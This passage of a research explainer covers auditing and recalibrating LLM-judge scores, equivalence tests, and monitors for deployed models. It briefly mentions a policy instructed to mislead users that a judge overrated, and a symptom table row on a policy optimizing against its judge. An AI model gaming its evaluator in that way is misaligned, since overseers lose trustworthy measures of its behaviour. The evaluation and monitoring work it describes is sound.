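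The calibration improved the scores much more than the ranking. Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling rates, the version with length ordered 94.4 percent of policy pairs correctly, compared with 90.9 percent for raw judge scores. Intervals based on raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Calibrated intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time when they came from a bootstrap that refitted the calibration and added the mean remaining error. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

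For the audit, the researchers fitted the calibration on the base policy and tested it on the other four, with GPT-5 labels on a quarter of the answers. The clone, premium and parallel universe policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean remaining error of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge overrated it by 31 points out of 100 on average.

These results are weak evidence about whether a calibration would hold against human experts. Both graders were OpenAI models with the same instructions, so they may share preferences that experts don't have. The one failure was also extreme. With a standard deviation of 0.4, about 20 labels would usually be enough to detect an error of 0.31, and few companies would need an audit to know that a chatbot instructed to mislead people is bad.

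It is also unclear whether the unhelpful policy's score of about 0.48 is corrected. The paper describes it as corrected and says the error doesn't change the policy's rank, because 0.48 is well below the other policies' scores of about 0.75. But if 0.48 already includes the correction of −0.31, the uncorrected score was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. The high ranking accuracy suggests that 0.48 is the uncorrected score and the true score is about 0.17.

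### A subtler failure

A smaller experiment by Landesberg and Narayan comes closer to an ordinary evaluation. Five policies wrote programs for 257 problems from MBPP, a set of short coding tasks. Unit tests supplied the true labels, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The calibration from a standard GPT-4o policy held for two other GPT-4o policies with different prompts. It failed for programs by GPT-4o mini itself, where the mean remaining error was −0.065 (p = 0.006), and for deliberately buggy programs, where it was −0.28.

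A judge that can hardly tell right programs from wrong ones would explain the first failure more simply than the paper's explanation, which is that the judge prefers its own work. The paper reports that the judge's average Youden's index on code is only 0.05. Such a judge would give both policies nearly the same calibrated score, although GPT-4o mini's programs passed the tests 80.9 percent of the time and the standard policy's passed 87.4 percent. Because of that 6.5-point difference, the audit would find an error of about −0.065 even without any self-preference.

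Errors between these extremes also occur with real agents and experts. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. When the analysis corrected each agent's score using the judges' error rates on the other agents, the remaining errors ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points.

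### How little a pass can prove

An audit with m labels and a two-sided 5 percent test has an 80 percent chance of finding a mean error of

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √m

where σ is the standard deviation of the remaining errors. With σ = 0.4, and treating the old calibration as fixed:

| Labels | Error found 80% of the time | Chance of finding an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 24% |
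| 200 | 0.08 | 42% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | more than 99% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With 50 labels, an audit would detect an error like the one on GPT-4o mini's programs only about one time in five.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that the old calibration still holds. Suppose 50 labels give a mean remaining error of +0.05. The p-value is about 0.4, so the audit passes easily, but the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.16, so the old calibration could be 16 points off.

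The audit tests only the average error, which can be zero even if the judge is 10 points too generous on half of the answers and 10 points too harsh on the other half. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the errors within each tenth of the score range. With 200 labels, there are 20 per tenth, enough to detect errors of about 0.25.

### Equivalence tests and many audits

An ordinary audit keeps the old calibration unless the labels prove it wrong, so a team with few labels will nearly always pass. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company first states a tolerance, say 5 points, and keeps the old calibration only if the whole 90% interval for the mean remaining error lies between −0.05 and +0.05. If the true error is 5 points or more, the chance of passing is at most 5 percent. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at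 the 5 percent level.)

With σ = 0.4, no calibration can pass this test on an audit of 50 labels, because the interval is 0.19 wide. With 200 labels, a perfect calibration would pass only about 10 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 550 labels, or about 1,100 if the calibration's true error is 2 points, which is well within the tolerance.

Running many audits raises the risk of error in either kind of test. With 20 policies and ordinary 5 percent tests, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one sound calibration fails. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so Landesberg and Narayan required p < 0.0125 to fail a calibration when they tested four policies. But this stricter threshold also lets more bad calibrations pass. At 20 policies, detecting an error of 0.05 with 80 percent power takes about 960 labels per policy instead of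 500. In an equivalence test, the 5 percent limits the chance of passing a bad calibration, so dividing it by 20 makes passing harder.

### Fresh labels can recalibrate as well as test

Once the company has a random sample of labels from the September pool, it can correct the score directly:

estimate = mean f in the pool + mean remaining error in the audit sample

This is the difference estimator with the old calibration in place of the raw score. It is unbiased whether or not that calibration still holds. In the example, 200 labels remove the 7-point error and give an interval of about ±5.5 points if the judge has scored the whole pool.

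For a single average, replacing the old correction takes fewer labels than showing that it is still good enough. Estimating the September average to within ±5 points takes about 250 labels, while an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points takes about 550. The ratio is about 2.2 at every tolerance.

Experiments support using the fresh labels for correction. On a partly simulated benchmark of AI agents, Ameur and colleagues compared this with reusing the judge's error rates from earlier attempts, estimated separately for 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. Reusing the old rates gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 calibration labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Correcting with fresh labels on a random 12 percent of the attempts kept the average error at about 2 points.

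*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies a related problem, correcting a judge's stated confidence when it moves from one kind of task to another. The paper's test for a failed correction detected only 13 percent of failures, even with 1,024 labels. Recalibrating the judge's confidence with 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 9 percent, against 34 percent for a correction carried over from the old task. The comparison somewhat favors recalibration because the test is conservative. At 95 percent confidence, with 1,024 labels from each task, its formula subtracts a safety margin of about 0.30 from the observed discrepancy, while a t-test with that many labels could detect a mean error of about 0.035. The labels also came from automatic rules, and each final test used only 24 items. Still, the paper's warning that "non-rejection is not approval" applies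 to any audit.

### Recalibrating only after a failed audit

Many teams would keep the old correction if the audit passes and switch to the new labels if it fails. Each step looks reasonable, but the reported intervals ignore the choice between them. Suppose the old correction came from 2,000 labels, which give an interval of ± 1.8 points, and the audit uses 200. The table shows how often the final interval contains the true score:

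| True error of the old calibration | Audit fails | Coverage if the team recalibrates only after failure | Coverage if it always recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6% | 92% | 95% |
| 2 points | 12% | 45% | 95% |
| 5 points | 43% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 points | 93% | 91% | 95% |

Moderate shifts in the judge's mean error since the old labels were collected do the most damage, because the audit often misses them and the team then reports a narrow interval around the wrong value. When the true shift is 5 points, the audits that fail estimate it at 7.6 points on average, because audits with larger estimates are more likely to fail. When there is no shift, a failure usually means that the new sample is unrepresentative by chance, and recalibrating on it replaces a good correction with a bad one.

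Drawing a second set of labels after a failed test would fix the intervals reported after a failure, but not those reported after a pass. The simplest solution is to decide in advance to add the new mean error whatever the test shows. The company can still publish the test result so readers can see how well the old calibration lasted.

### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit makes more sense when one result will cover many later reports. Estimating a weekly score to within 5 points from fresh labels would take about 12,000 labels over 50 weeks. Four equivalence audits a year, at 550 labels each, would take 2,200. This saving is valid only if the weeks between audits resemble the audited weeks, so the company should audit again after any change to the chatbot, the judge or the users.

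A team may also need to know whether a score it has already published was right, or it may use the calibrated scores of individual answers, for example to decide which ones a human should review. Correcting the average doesn't help there, but an audit by score range can show where the calibration has failed.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Some teams want to check continuously instead of auditing occasionally. Checking ordinary intervals repeatedly is unsafe, as Li's false alarms with repeated z-tests showed. Ameur and colleagues checked 200 simulated streams after every attempt, up to 3,000 attempts. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. Anytime-valid intervals did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

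Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined such intervals with PPI++. At each step, their monitor makes a new estimate of the model's error rate from a few labelled and many unlabelled inputs, then averages the estimates so far. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate > upper bound on the error rate before deployment + tolerance

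The monitor recalculates the judge's error from new labels instead of reusing an old calibration, so it needs no assumption about the judge's quality. But it needs at least one true label at every step.

In one experiment, the monitor tracked a small Qwen model's errors on benchmark questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. With GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, it came at about step 450. The experiments allowed a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarms further.

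Averaging over all steps also makes the monitor slow to react after a long good period. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent and the tolerance is a 5-point rise. The true average crosses the limit 67 steps after the jump if there were 200 good steps before it, and 334 steps after if there were 1,000. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting declines, so a team that cares about short failures should restart the average regularly and divide its false-alarm allowance among the restarts. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk, also notes that such monitors detect a crossed threshold but don't identify the source of the risk.

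Other methods let the company choose which outputs to label as it goes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested one with judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors or failed together on about 8 percent of items. The method's intervals stayed valid in all three cases.

### After a failed audit

The company has five options, in rough order of preference:

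1. **Recalibrate.** Add the mean remaining error from the fresh labels, or refit the calibration on them. Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting because the simple addition corrects only the average, but for an average score that is enough. To avoid the problem in the coverage table, the company should have planned to do this from the start or should draw new labels now.
2. **Stratify.** The error may come from one kind of answer. If the calibration is right for English answers but 35 points too high for Spanish ones, and a fifth of the pool is Spanish, the overall error is 7 points. Labelling more Spanish answers then narrows the interval most efficiently. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so the company should confirm the pattern on labels that did not suggest it.
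3. **Widen the interval by a stated bound.** This is for answers that experts can no longer label, perhaps because the company kept only the judge's scores. If it can defend the claim that the judge's mean error has moved by at most 5 points, it can add 5 points to each side of the old interval. Ameur and colleagues insist that such a bound come from outside evidence. In one of their examples, the calibration said nothing about 20 percent of an agent's attempts. Allowing any success rate on those gave a range from 0.445 to 0.645, which contained the true rate of 0.525. Extrapolating from short attempts gave 0.431.
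4. **Report the expert labels alone.** This is best when the judge is too poor or unstable to help, or when there are too few labels to tune PPI++.
5. **Withhold the claim.** With neither random labels nor a defensible bound, the company has no basis for a score. Landesberg and Narayan allow rankings among policies that all passed the audit, but errors too small for the audit to find can still reverse a close ranking. Ameur and colleagues rank one system above another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

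### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The audit fails, but the judge's scores on the anchor set are stable | The outputs have changed | Compare remaining errors by topic, length and language |
| Scores on the anchor set have moved | The judge has changed | Rescore the labelled answers with the current judge |
| Experts change old verdicts mostly in one direction | The experts' standard has changed | Relabel under the current rule |
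| The mean error is near zero, but groups differ widely | Errors cancel out | Stratify, and check whether the mix of groups is stable |
| Many scores lie outside the range of the calibration sample | New kinds of output | Label outputs with those scores |
| The judge's score rises while the experts' average stays flat | Optimization against the judge | Label a random sample from the final policy |
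| Youden's index is near zero or differs between models | The judge is weak or treats models differently | Compare with expert labels alone, for each model |
| The interval is much narrower than the judge's quality would suggest | Somebody tuned the judge on the calibration labels | Repeat the correction with untouched labels |
| A rate is negative, or its interval has zero width | Too few positives | Use an exact interval and label more outputs |
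| A few labels decide the result | Extreme weights | Report the effective sample size and label more of the rare groups |

Several causes can occur together. For example, a judge update in the same week as a product release may produce the first two symptoms at once.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a corrected score only if they know how the company obtained it. A report should state:

- the target pool and period, and how the company chose the outputs to label, with each output's chance of selection if the chances differed
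- how many labels it collected, and how many outputs it dropped or the experts skipped, with reasons (Landesberg and Narayan account for each of their 39 missing prompts)
- who supplied the labels and under what rule, and whether a language model took the experts' place
- the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and scoring dates
- whether anyone used the same labels to tune or choose the judge
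- the estimator, the raw and corrected scores, and the interval
- the mean remaining error for each policy, with its own interval, and not just "passed"
- the tolerance, the number of audits and interim looks, and whether the company fixed its response to a failure in advance.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds the provider and the numerical precision of the model's calculations, which can change its output even when everything else is the same. Users of commercial APIs usually can't control the precision, so the paper describes regular drift checks as especially important for them.
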